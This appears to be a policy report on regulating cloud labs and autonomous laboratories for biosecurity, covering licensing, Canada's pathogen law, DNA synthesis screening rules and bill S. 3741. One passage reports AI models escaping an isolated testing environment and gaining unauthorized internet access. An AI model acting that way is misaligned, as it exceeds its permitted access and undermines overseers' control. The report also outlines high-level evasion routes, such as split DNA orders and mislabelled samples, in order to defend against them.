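By August 2026, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues at Harvard were treating AI science agents and autonomous laboratories as risks in their own right. They predict that autonomous labs, combined with language models and other AI tools, will be able to make new pathogens "without a human in the loop". They also expect laboratories to have less reason to keep people involved as the technology improves. This is plausible, since much of the saving from automation comes from using less staff time. But they give no timeframe for their prediction, and they support it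 mainly with evidence about AI in general.

Governments and think tanks cite, for example, METR, a non-profit organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. METR estimated in 2025 that this length was doubling about every seven months, and in 2026 that it was doubling every 4.3 months. This is strong evidence that agents are improving at work they can do on a computer, but much weaker evidence about laboratory work, where a blocked pipette or a contaminated plate can stop even a well-planned experiment.

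Researchers have begun to test agents on biological work. In a June 2026 RAND report, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues evaluated how well seven AI agents could choose and operate biological tools, which malicious actors could misuse to design weapons. The agents managed the first interactions with the tools, which the researchers thought could reduce the expertise a malicious user needs. They recommended further tests of whether agents can carry out design work. The results concern an earlier stage than operating a cloud lab, and they do not show that an agent could get a dangerous experiment past a provider.

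Human staff also remain more involved than the phrase "without a human in the loop" implies. During Ginkgo's experiments with OpenAI, its engineers had to adjust reagents by hand, even though these were repetitive, large-scale tests, which automation handles best. Guerra used milder language in the RAND podcast in October 2026, describing AI "co-scientists" that can help plan and carry out laboratory tasks and, in the wrong hands, could lower the barriers to dangerous experiments.

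An agent could also cause trouble without a malicious user. In 2024 CNAS warned that as laboratories became more automated, they would face the kinds of failure that have long affected other complex automated systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated testing environment and gained unauthorized internet access, a disclosure that CNAS researchers called a "warning shot" in a commentary. The incident involved no laboratory equipment, but it is relevant because a cloud lab that lets an agent work within preset limits relies on the agent staying within them.

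Sherwood-Randall and colleagues at Harvard object that no uniform rules require cloud labs to distinguish legitimate researchers from malicious ones, but their proposed remedy does not fully address this concern. For cloud labs specifically, they recommend extending biosafety levels, the graded standards for containing hazardous organisms, to all commercial cloud labs and contract research organizations in the United States. Biosafety levels protect staff and the public from accidents but would not help a provider detect a customer who was lying. Their separate recommendation, for a law covering both privately and federally funded high-risk biological research, comes closer to addressing the problem. They also write that the White House had yet to publish its revised policy on such research, although the policy had come out on 20 July.

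### How many cloud labs are there?

Rob Reid, a guest on Sam Harris's podcast *Making Sense*, has claimed that there are "dozens, maybe a hundred" cloud labs and that they are a major emerging source of biological risk. RAND's overview covered 15 worldwide. Critics of Reid's figure think outsiders could use fewer than 15, since most of the labs RAND found appear to be internal platforms for private organizations.

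In March 2026, the main commercial services open to outside scientists were Emerald Cloud Lab, Ginkgo Bioworks and Strateos (formerly Transcriptic). Strateos was already shifting from hosting experiments to installing its software at customers' sites. A few other companies, such as Arctoris and Adaptyv Bio, call themselves cloud labs but offer a narrower range of work with less automation.

Much of the disagreement about the number of labs comes from definitions. A handful of labs accept outside customers and run varied experiments. Including companies' internal platforms brings the count close to RAND's figure, and if every contract research organization with some robots is included, it could be far higher. The narrow count is the most useful for judging whether a stranger could rent a lab. An employee or a hacker could misuse an internal platform, but customer screening rules would not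 prevent that.

Access has also been harder than early enthusiasts expected. In 2019 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that Transcriptic's customers could sign up with a name, an email address, some details of their organization and a means of payment, and that the average experiment at Emerald cost $25. By 2026 Emerald's contracts reportedly started above $250,000 a year. New customers usually have to discuss their protocol with the provider's staff and adapt it to the provider's software and instruments. A malicious customer would have to keep up a false story throughout those conversations.

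The same critics doubt that cloud labs are well suited to making pathogens. Such work tends to involve small, unusual procedures, while automation is most useful when a customer repeats one procedure many times. They are more concerned that someone could use a cloud lab to gather data for improving a pathogen, and they think conventional contract research organizations are a likelier route for the other work. Contract research is also a far bigger industry, with about $92 billion of business in 2025 according to a market estimate that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite. The critics still support screening cloud lab customers and protocols, and think it sensible to develop that screening while the risk is low.

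### Known cases

No one is publicly known to have used a cloud lab to work toward a biological or chemical weapon. The past attempts that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe used other means. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried several times to develop biological agents in the years around its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. These cases are evidence that some people want such weapons, but not that cloud labs would have helped them.

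The closest recent evidence concerns AI models. Anthropic has disclosed five cases in which users hid which country they were in while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins, according to War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. Cloud labs therefore have reason to check where their customers are, since someone who deceives an AI company could also try to deceive a laboratory. The cases do not establish that any of the users intended to make a weapon or approached a laboratory.

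Jeff Alstott, a former National Security Council official who was then at RAND, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2023 that classified records contained "fairly recent close-ish calls" in which non-state actors had tried to use biological weapons on a strategic scale. CNAS quotes the remark, but because the records are classified, outsiders cannot check what happened or what equipment those groups used.

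With so few cases to study, people rely on judgment, and they disagree widely. At the National Academies workshop, Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock presented research in which experts and skilled generalist forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe this century. The generalists were less worried on the whole, although opinions varied greatly within both groups. The researchers spent months encouraging the two groups to discuss their reasons, but few participants changed their minds.

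## Should cloud labs be licensed or registered?

A company in the United States can open a cloud lab without permission from any biosecurity agency, provided it avoids select agents and scheduled chemicals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, apart from the select agent program, no overarching federal law enforces laboratory biosafety and biosecurity with penalties. A government that wanted a list of cloud labs, or the power to close one, would need new legislation. It could choose among four instruments that would give it different amounts of power.

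| Instrument | What the lab must do | What the state may do |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell a government office that it exists and what work it does | Ask questions and fine a lab that stays silent, but not stop it from opening |
| Registration | Join an official list before operating and keep its entry up to date | Share the list and punish unregistered labs, but not turn away a lab that has completed the form |
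| Accreditation by a third party | Satisfy a private body that it meets a standard | Require or reward the certificate and choose which bodies to trust, while the private body judges the lab |
| Licence | Persuade a regulator that it can operate safely | Refuse permission, attach conditions, inspect, and suspend or revoke the licence |

The biggest step is from registration to licensing, because an official who issues licences must judge whether a lab should operate at all, not just check that its form is complete. Legislators don't always use the words this way. Select agent "registration" is really a licence, because the government can refuse it. The EU's directive on genetically modified micro-organisms combines notification with official consent for the riskiest work.

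Accreditation leaves the technical judgement to a private body. That might suit cloud labs, since a government would probably struggle to hire enough people who understand laboratory robots. But a lab usually pays the body that accredits it and can look for a more lenient one, so the government would still have to check the accreditors.

### Proposals so far

Few published proposals name cloud labs, and the most prominent ones don't call for licensing them. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues come closest to doing so. They want to apply biosafety levels to commercial cloud labs and contract research organizations, and to create a federal framework for autonomous laboratories that exceed set thresholds of biological capability, alone or in combination with advanced AI models. They don't give the thresholds or say whether a lab would need permission to operate. They mention licensing only for DNA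 synthesis, and suggest that the government consider a scheme for suppliers, customers or both.

Their recommendation on biosafety levels would require more legislation than it seems to. The levels come from a federal manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, which many US labs follow. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, describes the manual as advisory and "not a regulatory requirement". To extend it to cloud labs, Congress would first have to make some version of the manual binding and decide who would enforce it.

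Other proposals are narrower. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) suggested compulsory network security standards for biofoundries and said contract research organizations should sequence customers' samples before running them. The licences it discussed were for developers of AI design tools. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense asked for investment in monitoring cloud labs without proposing a licence or a register.

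The main bill on cloud labs in Congress would build more of them. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises Congress, summarizes the bill in *Cloud Labs to Advance Biotechnology Act (Cloud LAB Act)* (2026). The National Science Foundation would set up a national network, with at least two new cloud labs within two years and five within four. It would first have to assess existing US cloud labs and plan for access and cybersecurity. The assessment would amount to a one-time census, although the summary mentions no requirement for private labs to respond. The foundation could probably also require labs to meet safety conditions to join the network, but labs that stayed out could ignore them.

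The most detailed design for a regulator comes from general biosafety policy. In *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority to Safeguard U.S. Leadership*, Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025) call for a federal agency that would report to the president and not fund or conduct research. Every lab that used especially dangerous organisms or did high-risk dual-use research would have to register, whoever paid for the work, and so would DNA suppliers. The labs would also need certification from the agency or a third party that they met safety standards. The agency would watch for purchases of equipment, materials and services that suggest such research, partly to find labs that should have registered.

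Snyder and colleagues mention that researchers can now outsource entire experiments, but the registration duty they propose depends on the organism and the research. A cloud lab would have to register if it grew a dangerous virus, but not if it tested enzymes. Their proposal is therefore not a licensing scheme for cloud labs, though such a scheme could reuse much of it.

### Which labs would the rule cover?

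Anyone drafting a rule for cloud labs has to decide which feature makes a lab subject to it. Remote access is a weak test by itself, because customers of ordinary contract research organizations are also remote and send their requests by email. A university scientist who checks a robot from home would count as a remote user too. If the rule covered only orders placed through software, a provider could avoid it by taking orders over the telephone.

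The US government's 2024 definition also requires a range of techniques, but a lab with a narrow range can still be dangerous. A lab that only grew viruses would deserve more attention than one that offered 200 kinds of routine chemical analysis.

A rule based on whether a lab can make or grow biological material would be closer to the actual danger. It would cover a lab that builds an organism from a customer's file but miss one that only measures samples, however useful the data were to a malicious customer. It would also miss toxic chemicals unless the law named them separately.

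Throughput, such as the number of plates a lab can run in a week, is easy to measure but hard to turn into a sensible threshold. Someone trying to improve a pathogen might want thousands of measurements, while someone making a small amount of a toxin might need one successful run. Any threshold would also become outdated as lab robots improved.

The remaining possible legal trigger is unsupervised operation. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) place laboratory work run by AI agents in their highest risk tier, because the possible consequences grow with the agent's autonomy and access to tools. They describe the tiers as a rough guide, not a validated scoring system. A rule based on unsupervised operation could cover very modest equipment. Chan and colleagues cite tests in which scripts written by an OpenAI model directed a liquid-handling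 robot to assemble DNA correctly, and many ordinary labs own such robots. But a large provider might avoid the rule by having a technician press a button before each run.

A workable definition would have to combine some of these features. Consider two candidates:

- **Service definition:** a laboratory that uses automated equipment to run experiments for outside customers, who specify them in software.
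- **Capability definition:** a laboratory, whoever uses it, where automated equipment can make, alter or grow biological material without a person supervising each run.

The service definition is close to those of the US government and of Brockmann and colleagues. The capability definition reflects the worry about autonomy.

| Facility | Service definition | Capability definition |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial cloud lab | Covers it | Covers it if it makes or grows material; misses it if it only tests samples or if staff supervise every run |
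| University's shared robot facility | Misses it while only the university's researchers use it; covers it once outsiders do | Covers it, even if students use it only to grow harmless yeast |
| Contract research organization | Misses it if customers explain what they want in a meeting | Covers it if it is highly automated; misses it if technicians do the work by hand |
| Drug company's internal lab | Misses it | Covers it, although no stranger can place an order |

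Brockmann and colleagues report that Emerald Cloud Lab used its commercial platform to set up the first university-based cloud lab, at Carnegie Mellon University, in 2021. Under the service definition, the same kind of equipment could be regulated at a company but not on a campus. This is partly reasonable, because a university knows its own researchers better than a company knows its customers. But a single outside collaborator would bring the whole facility under the rule, so the law would probably need to exempt a small amount of outside work.

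A worse gap is that both definitions can miss contract research organizations, which some critics consider a likelier route for misuse than cloud labs. The service definition misses those whose customers don't use software, and the capability definition misses those with few robots. Either definition could push malicious customers towards the type of lab that suits them better.

Whether a rule should cover a drug company's internal lab depends on the rule's purpose. If the aim is to stop strangers from renting a laboratory, a definition based on what a lab can do burdens the company needlessly, because its lab has no outside customers. If the aim is to stop an AI agent from exceeding its instructions, the internal lab matters too, because an agent could do that just as easily there.

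If the concern is labs running experiments for strangers, a better definition might leave out automation. It could cover any lab whose experiments for outsiders involve making, altering or growing biological material, or handling highly toxic chemicals. Cloud labs and contract research organizations would then be treated alike. However, the rule would cover a great many firms, most of which do ordinary work for drug makers. It would be reasonable to require that many firms to register, but hard to justify requiring a full licence for each one.

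### Canada's licences for pathogens and toxins

Canada licenses what people do with dangerous organisms, so it doesn't have to define a type of laboratory. Under the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, which came fully into force in December 2015, a person generally needs a licence to knowingly possess, use, produce, store or transfer a covered pathogen or toxin. The Act divides pathogens into risk groups and covers all but the lowest, including pathogens that are not on its lists but fit the description of a covered group. The Public Health Agency of Canada runs the system.

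The health minister can issue a licence only if the work poses no undue risk to public health or safety. The licence sets out the permitted activities and can include conditions. Applicants who plan to do research must also explain how their organization will manage biosafety and biosecurity risks. Licence holders appoint a biological safety officer, and people who work with the most security-sensitive agents need a security clearance. Inspectors can visit, and the minister can suspend or revoke a licence.

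Canada's rules apply to both publicly and privately funded work. A Canadian lab would need a licence to fill a privately funded order for virus variants if the virus belonged to a covered risk group. The same order could go unreviewed in the United States.

GAO compared the biosafety documents of ten G20 members with US guidance and found that Canada's had comparable language for most of the extra precautions the United States recommends for high-risk agents. Snyder and colleagues consider Canada's framework more cohesive than the US one and praise its collaborative approach to compliance. Neither comparison shows that licensing has prevented misuse. GAO reviewed only the text of the documents and did not evaluate how well any country enforces them.

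A cloud lab would fit awkwardly into this system. This may already be a practical problem, since Brockmann and colleagues list Canada among the countries where cloud labs have appeared. A university applying for a licence can describe the pathogens its scientists study and the work they plan to do, but a cloud lab's work depends on what customers will order. If the regulator grants a licence broad enough for almost any order, it approves the lab without knowing much about what the lab will do, while a narrow licence causes the same delays as a select agent certificate. The regulator could license categories of work, such as growing common cell lines or testing disinfectants, and require separate approval for orders outside them.

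Checks on people would also need rethinking. Security clearances make sense when the people who choose the experiments also enter the laboratory. In a cloud lab, the technicians might all have clearance while the person directing the work is in another country. A cloud lab's licence would therefore have to require some checks on customers, which a conventional lab's licence mostly doesn't need.

A Canadian lab needs a licence if it *knowingly* works with a covered pathogen, which is fair to a lab that receives a mislabelled sample. Such mistakes should be fairly rare when the sender and recipient work in the same building. But a cloud lab may never meet the sender, and a dishonest customer could exploit the rule by mislabelling a sample on purpose. Sequencing samples on arrival, as Moulange and colleagues suggest, would help, and a regulator could require it for samples that might contain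 living organisms. Sequencing would add cost and delay, and would not identify a toxic chemical.

Canada's Act also doesn't require a licence for much of what cloud labs do, including work with harmless microbes, most purified proteins and most toxic chemicals. That is sensible for a law about disease and toxins, but it means the licences can't provide a full list of a country's cloud labs. A government that wanted such a list would have to require labs to register separately.

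### Running a licensing scheme

In the United States, the choice of regulator would be contentious. Snyder and colleagues count at least eight federal programs that share responsibility for biosafety and biosecurity, spread across four agencies and two departments. NIH has much of the expertise, but it also funds research, and they argue that an agency shouldn't regulate work it funds. They propose an independent authority that would take over the select agent program and write one set of rules for the whole country.

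Gillum, Moritz and colleagues warn in *Charting a New Course for Biosafety in a Changing World* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022) that combining biosafety and biosecurity could weaken both. Biosafety grew out of microbiology and worker protection, while biosecurity has more in common with defence and law enforcement, and few practitioners know both fields well. They were criticizing a draft World Health Organization framework, but the difficulty would be greater for cloud labs, whose regulator would also need people who understand software and hacking. Few commercial labs fit the narrow definition of a cloud lab, so Congress might prefer to expand the select agent program, which already inspects laboratories. The program would need some new staff and new legal authority over labs that hold no select agents.

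A regulator could use the ten components that GAO identified in US biosafety guidance as a starting point for licence conditions. They include risk assessment, staff training, emergency plans, research review, and an inventory of biological materials. Most would be easy to apply to cloud labs, but risk assessment would not, because institutions are expected to assess each research project before it starts. A university might begin a few dozen projects with dangerous organisms in a year, whereas a busy cloud lab might receive that many orders in a week. To assess them properly, the lab would have to sort them first and reserve expert review for the unusual ones. The ten components also barely cover customers, so a licence based on them alone would mainly prevent accidents rather than misuse.

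A licence for a service would need extra conditions on network security, because a hacker who took over a customer's account could order experiments in that customer's name. It would also need to require the lab to report changes of ownership. Brockmann and colleagues warn that a state might buy or fund a start-up to gain its know-how, and a licence that passed automatically to the new owner would make this easier. A licence could also require the lab to tell the regulator before letting AI agents submit runs without approval, since that would change the risk even if the building and equipment stayed the same.

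Snyder and colleagues would base the frequency of inspections on the risk of the work and the lab's record, which seems right for cloud labs as well. Inspectors might visit a lab that grows disease-causing organisms every year, and one that only tests purified proteins once before it opens and rarely after that. Inspectors can check during a visit whether the freezers lock and the safety cabinets work, but they would miss many of the experiments, which change every day. Because automated labs record what their machines do, a regulator could also ask for the records of a random sample of orders and check whether the lab handled them as its licence required.

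After a violation, the regulator needs options between a warning letter and closure. Snyder and colleagues propose treating most problems as a chance to learn, with tougher measures for labs that refuse to cooperate, delay or offend repeatedly, and immediate penalties for recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing. A lab could appeal to a review board that includes outside experts. Graduated penalties matter more for a cloud lab than for an ordinary one, because suspending a cloud lab's whole licence would halt the work of every customer, nearly all of them innocent. A regulator with only that power might hesitate to use it. It could act more readily if it were able to stop one category of experiment, or bar the lab from taking new customers, while the remaining work continued.

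### The case for licensing and the objections

Much of the case for registration is that it would show which labs exist. Nobody has an agreed count of cloud labs, but a country that required labs to notify it could count those in its own territory. Snyder and colleagues would also give public health officials and emergency managers priority access to their register, so that they know what a building contains before there is a fire or an outbreak nearby. None of this requires a licence, and a short annual form would achieve most of it.

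The argument for a licence is that officials could stop a careless lab before anyone was hurt. Suppose a US provider with no federal funding kept accepting alarming orders that involved no select agents. To close it, officials would have to find a law it had broken. Under a licensing scheme, they could suspend its licence for carelessness alone. Careful providers might also benefit, because competitors could no longer save money by skipping the same checks.

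Some evidence suggests that the laboratory is a sensible place to intervene. Chan and colleagues describe a randomized study in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks based on part of a method for building viruses. Access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve their ability to complete the tasks, though it led to modest gains on intermediate steps. If physical work is still the obstacle, governments have good reason to monitor the businesses that sell it. But the study did not test whether a cloud lab would have removed that obstacle, and Chan and colleagues also cite a later analysis arguing that researchers have overstated the importance of hands-on skill.

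Vague scope is a serious objection, as the two definitions show. Operating without a licence would presumably be an offence, so a firm would need to know in advance whether it needed one. Regulators can reduce the uncertainty by answering questions before a firm opens. Snyder and colleagues propose an advice office, separate from the enforcement staff, and legal protection for labs that follow its advice. This would help with borderline cases but would not fix a definition that covered the wrong labs.

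Critics can also point to the cost. *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), a white paper based on surveys, interviews and workshops, finds that US institutions apply biosafety policy unevenly, depending heavily on their resources and expertise. Brockmann and colleagues note that many start-ups are very small and may not yet have set up proper compliance. Much of the cost of a licence is fixed, because a firm with ten employees needs a safety officer and a security plan just as a large one does. Established cloud labs could probably afford this, but a new competitor or a university facility might not, so the scheme could protect the companies already in the market.

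The usual reply is to match the burden to the risk. Every lab that runs biological or highly toxic chemical experiments for outsiders could be required to register, and only those that grow or alter disease-causing organisms, or make highly toxic substances, would need a licence. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would also help offset the cost of safety rules with tax credits and preference in government purchasing. A tiered scheme seems much easier to defend than a licence for every cloud lab. But a lab might describe its work as low-risk to avoid needing a licence, so inspectors would have to visit some of the labs that only registered.

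Snyder and colleagues answer the broader worry about innovation by pointing to Switzerland, Canada and the United Kingdom. All three have more unified rules than the United States, and by their account, life science research there is at least as productive. This suggests that firm oversight and good science can coexist. It is weaker evidence about the effect of licensing a young service industry, whose customers and investors could move to a country with looser rules.

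A licence might also give customers and officials false assurance that a lab is safe, when it shows only that the lab satisfied an inspector some months earlier. The Issues in Science and Technology article argues that biosafety requirements that don't reflect the hazards of a particular site can take up researchers' time without making anyone safer. Even Snyder and colleagues, who want much more regulation, admit that little evidence exists on whether many current requirements work. Supporters of licensing can reply that a licence at least lets the state impose better checks as regulators learn which ones work. To learn this, a regulator would have to test labs as well as inspect them, for example by placing harmless orders that ought to raise questions and recording which labs ask any.

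## Should cloud labs be required by law to screen customers and experiments?

The United States has no general law that requires cloud labs to check who their customers are or what their experiments could be used for. The rules on made-to-order DNA and RNA come closest. In 2010 the government only advised DNA suppliers to screen their orders. It now attaches screening conditions to research funding, and bills in Congress would directly require suppliers to screen. These rules would cover only part of a cloud lab's work, but anyone drafting a broader requirement would probably start from them.

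### Synthesis screening since 2010

The federal health department, HHS, published draft guidance for DNA suppliers in November 2009 and received 22 responses in a 60-day comment period. The final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), was voluntary. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the industry turned the guidance into its own standards and updated them in 2017, and the government finished revising its guidance in 2023.

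The argument for voluntary rules in *Double-Edged DNA* (Issues in Science and Technology) was that regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when the technology changes. But under voluntary rules, a company that screens has costs that a competitor can avoid by not screening. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told KPBS (2019) that the price of genes kept falling while the cost of screening stayed roughly fixed. She wanted all federally funded researchers to buy from companies that followed screening guidelines, so that screening would bring in business.

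The framework that OSTP released on 29 April 2024 worked in much this way. It required recipients of federal research money to buy from companies that screened, but it didn't order any company to screen. ASPR explains that the requirement also applied to purchases of benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered a replacement for the gene synthesis screening framework and asked for proposals for new laws. The advocacy group ARI welcomed the request for proposals in its *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) because the framework did not cover buyers without federal funding. ARI wanted Congress to give regulators clear authority over DNA synthesis, possibly under the laws behind the select agent program.

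The replacement came 15 months late, which caused trouble for suppliers. Under the 2024 framework, the definition of a "sequence of concern", a stretch of DNA or RNA that could contribute to disease or toxicity, was due to change on 13 October 2026. Suppliers would have to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they didn't resemble anything on a government list. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government still hadn't issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this.

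On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the *2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which takes effect in stages until October 2027. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains that recipients and subrecipients of federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and use a screening system verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA and RNA. NIST will also test suppliers by posing as an adversary, whereas the old framework relied on suppliers to report their own compliance. New benchtop synthesizers must block any job that a verified system hasn't authorized, except for limited offline use.

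Reactions were favourable but guarded. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the magazine *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money for all its new work. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought an attacker could order many pieces shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them. Gronvall was concerned about the benchtop machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins but doesn't require it, so a cloud lab with an older synthesizer could presumably keep using it.

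### What S. 3741 would require

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 29 January 2026 that would apply to suppliers regardless of who their US customers are. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to write binding rules for "covered providers". These are anyone who "synthesizes and sells" DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and anyone who makes and sells or distributes synthesis equipment there. The definition includes a foreign company with US customers but excludes a US company that sells only abroad.

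Covered providers would have to check orders against a list of sequences of concern. The Commerce Department would keep the list and have a fast procedure for adding sequences provisionally. Providers would also have to verify each customer's identity and legitimacy. The rules could offer established institutions quicker review, and would exempt clearly harmless products from the customer checks. If a screening result were unclear, the provider could ask the government for technical help.

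To deal with split orders, providers would need a way to send information about suspicious orders to a shared system without exposing their customers' private data. If someone divided a virus gene among five companies, each company would see only one fragment, but the shared system could detect that the five fragments fit together. However, the system would receive information only about orders for *potential* sequences of concern, so it might miss a fragment that was too short or too ordinary for the company to suspect. The bill leaves the minimum length to the Commerce Department, which could set it lower than 50.

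Auditors would check whether providers had screened their orders and customers properly, and would run adversarial tests at random intervals. For example, a tester could place a disguised order for part of a dangerous gene and see whether the company shipped it. A provider that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem before losing its certification. Losing certification could hurt a provider more than a fine, because recipients of federal funds would have to buy from a provider that complied.

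The Attorney General could also sue violators for up to $500,000 if they are individuals and up to $750,000 otherwise. The bill doesn't make clear whether these limits apply to each violation or to a whole case. It lets the Attorney General sue over "false or misleading information", but only in connection with violations of providers' duties, so a customer who lied to a supplier might not be liable. The enforcement section also refers to a grace period in a paragraph that doesn't exist. A company facing a lawsuit would raise that mistake, though Congress could easily correct it.

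| | White House policy of November 2026 | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want their business | Every covered provider, whoever the buyer is |
| Records | Suppliers keep them for at least eight years | No period given |
| Reporting | Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI | Information on suspicious orders goes to a shared system for detecting split orders |
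| Main penalties | Loss of funding; up to five years without new federal funding | Loss of certification; damages of up to $500,000 or $750,000 |
| Review | At least every four years | At least every two years |

The two-year reviews partly address the complaint that regulations can't keep up with technology. A statute would also be much harder to undo than the White House policy, which a future president could withdraw.

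Compulsory screening has wide support. An open letter in its favour, which GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reported in June, was signed by life scientists, security experts and former White House officials. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a page by one of the organizers, also lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of US companies that make DNA. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) backed S. 3741 itself and noted that many leading US firms already meet the standards it would set. A mandate would cost those firms little and would remove the advantage of competitors that don't meet the standards. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) of the Federation of American Scientists, in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, were more interested in the 90-day review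 of federal biosecurity oversight that the bill would order.

This support has not yet produced a law. An April copy of AIP's legislative tracker, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), shows one co-sponsor for the bill and no action since its introduction. A second bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and sent to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither had passed by 12 November, when NTI urged the sponsors to merge them and aim for enactment early in the next Congress. Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would then have to start again.

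*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand that are parallel to those in the United States. Hopkins expects access to the US market to spread screening faster than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet American rules. She also warns of gridlock in Congress and of regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies gain too much influence over their regulator.

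### Would the bill cover a cloud lab?

S. 3741 does not mention cloud labs, so a lab's duties would depend on how it obtains and uses DNA.

When a cloud lab buys DNA, the supplier would screen the sequence and verify the lab as its customer. The lab would probably pass easily because it is a real company with a long record of orders, and it might even qualify for the quicker review meant for established institutions. But the lab's own customer chose the sequence, and the supplier may know nothing about that person. The bill requires checks on "customers" without defining the word. The Commerce Department could fill this gap by requiring suppliers to ask who the end user is, or by accepting the lab's own checks if auditors have approved them.

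**A lab that makes and sells DNA** to customers in the United States fits the definition of a covered provider. It would have to screen those orders like any other supplier, even if DNA made up only a small part of its business. A lab that resold DNA unchanged might fall outside the definition because it would not have synthesized the DNA. The bill expressly includes resellers of equipment but not resellers of DNA, which may be an oversight. NTI wants the final law to cover both.

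**A lab that makes DNA only for use inside a customer's experiment** is the hardest case. For example, a customer might send a gene sequence to a lab that synthesizes the gene, puts it into bacteria, measures the protein they make, destroys the bacteria and returns a spreadsheet. The lab has synthesized DNA, but whether it has sold any is a matter of interpretation, because the bill is not law and no court has had to decide.

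A cloud lab that makes a gene for a customer's experiment has probably not sold the gene, because the customer bought a measurement and received no DNA. A regulator could reply that the price of the experiment included the gene, and that the customer chose the sequence just as a buyer would. This argument would be stronger if the contract made the customer the owner of all materials, or if the lab shipped the engineered bacteria afterwards. The 2024 framework left a similar gap, since it covered a cloud lab only when the lab distributed the genetic material it made.

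The bill might still affect this lab indirectly. The manufacturer of its synthesizer would be a covered provider and would have to build some form of screening into the machine. The machine could then block a listed sequence. But the manufacturer's customer is the lab, so nobody would have to check the person who sent the instructions.

Congress could remove most of the doubt by changing a few words. If the definition covered anyone who synthesizes DNA or RNA "for another person, whether or not that person receives it", it would include all cloud labs that make DNA for customers, but not a drug company that makes DNA for its own scientists.

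Even with that change, the law would apply only to synthetic DNA and RNA. Gronvall objected to the November policy, arguing that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch. A cloud lab can also test a toxic chemical or grow a microbe it received by mail. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes synthesis screening as meant to stop shipments of dangerous genetic material, not to review every biology experiment. A full screening requirement for cloud labs would come much closer to reviewing every experiment.

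### What a wider duty would have to specify

The proposals that name cloud labs are brief. CNAS and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense both want more screening at cloud labs, but neither has drafted a law. The main argument for a legal duty to screen is that, as CNAS pointed out, one lab that doesn't screen can serve the customers that all the careful labs refuse.

A statute would first have to specify whose identity the lab must check. The account holder may be a university department with 40 researchers, or a company that resells access to others. The lab should know which person is responsible for each order and whom the work is for. If an AI science agent submits the order, the duty has to fall on a person or organization, since an agent has no legal identity to verify. The statute should also specify how often the lab must repeat the checks, because a legitimate start-up can later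 be sold.

The rules would have to cover materials from every source, including the lab's own stock. If a customer sends in a sample, the law could require the lab to obtain a declaration of its contents and to test it when the risk justifies the cost. Legislators could start with the existing lists of select agents, scheduled chemicals and sequences of concern. These lists would be fairly easy to enforce, although they would miss anything new.

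Protocol screening requires a legal test for what makes an experiment dangerous. The seven outcomes in the federal policy of July 2026 could serve as a first version for biology, but chemistry would need its own test. Applying either test would take expert judgement. Cloud labs could run into the same trouble that DNA suppliers had with the October deadline, when suppliers were expected to judge what a sequence does without guidance on how to do so. A whole experiment is even harder to judge than a sequence, and penalizing a cloud lab simply for guessing wrong would be unfair. The law could instead require the lab to follow a set procedure, with a qualified person reviewing uncertain cases, and punish the lab for skipping steps or ignoring its findings. Following the procedure might also serve as evidence of due care in a lawsuit.

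The duty also has to cover changes made during a run. In the enzyme test described earlier, replacing the enzyme with a toxin should require a new review, but diluting the substrate should not. A rule could require fresh screening when a customer adds an organism, gene or hazardous chemical, or asks the lab to make a new kind of measurement or ship a product that was originally meant to stay on site. The lab should compare each change with the plan it first approved, not just with the previous version, so that it notices when small changes add up to a large one.

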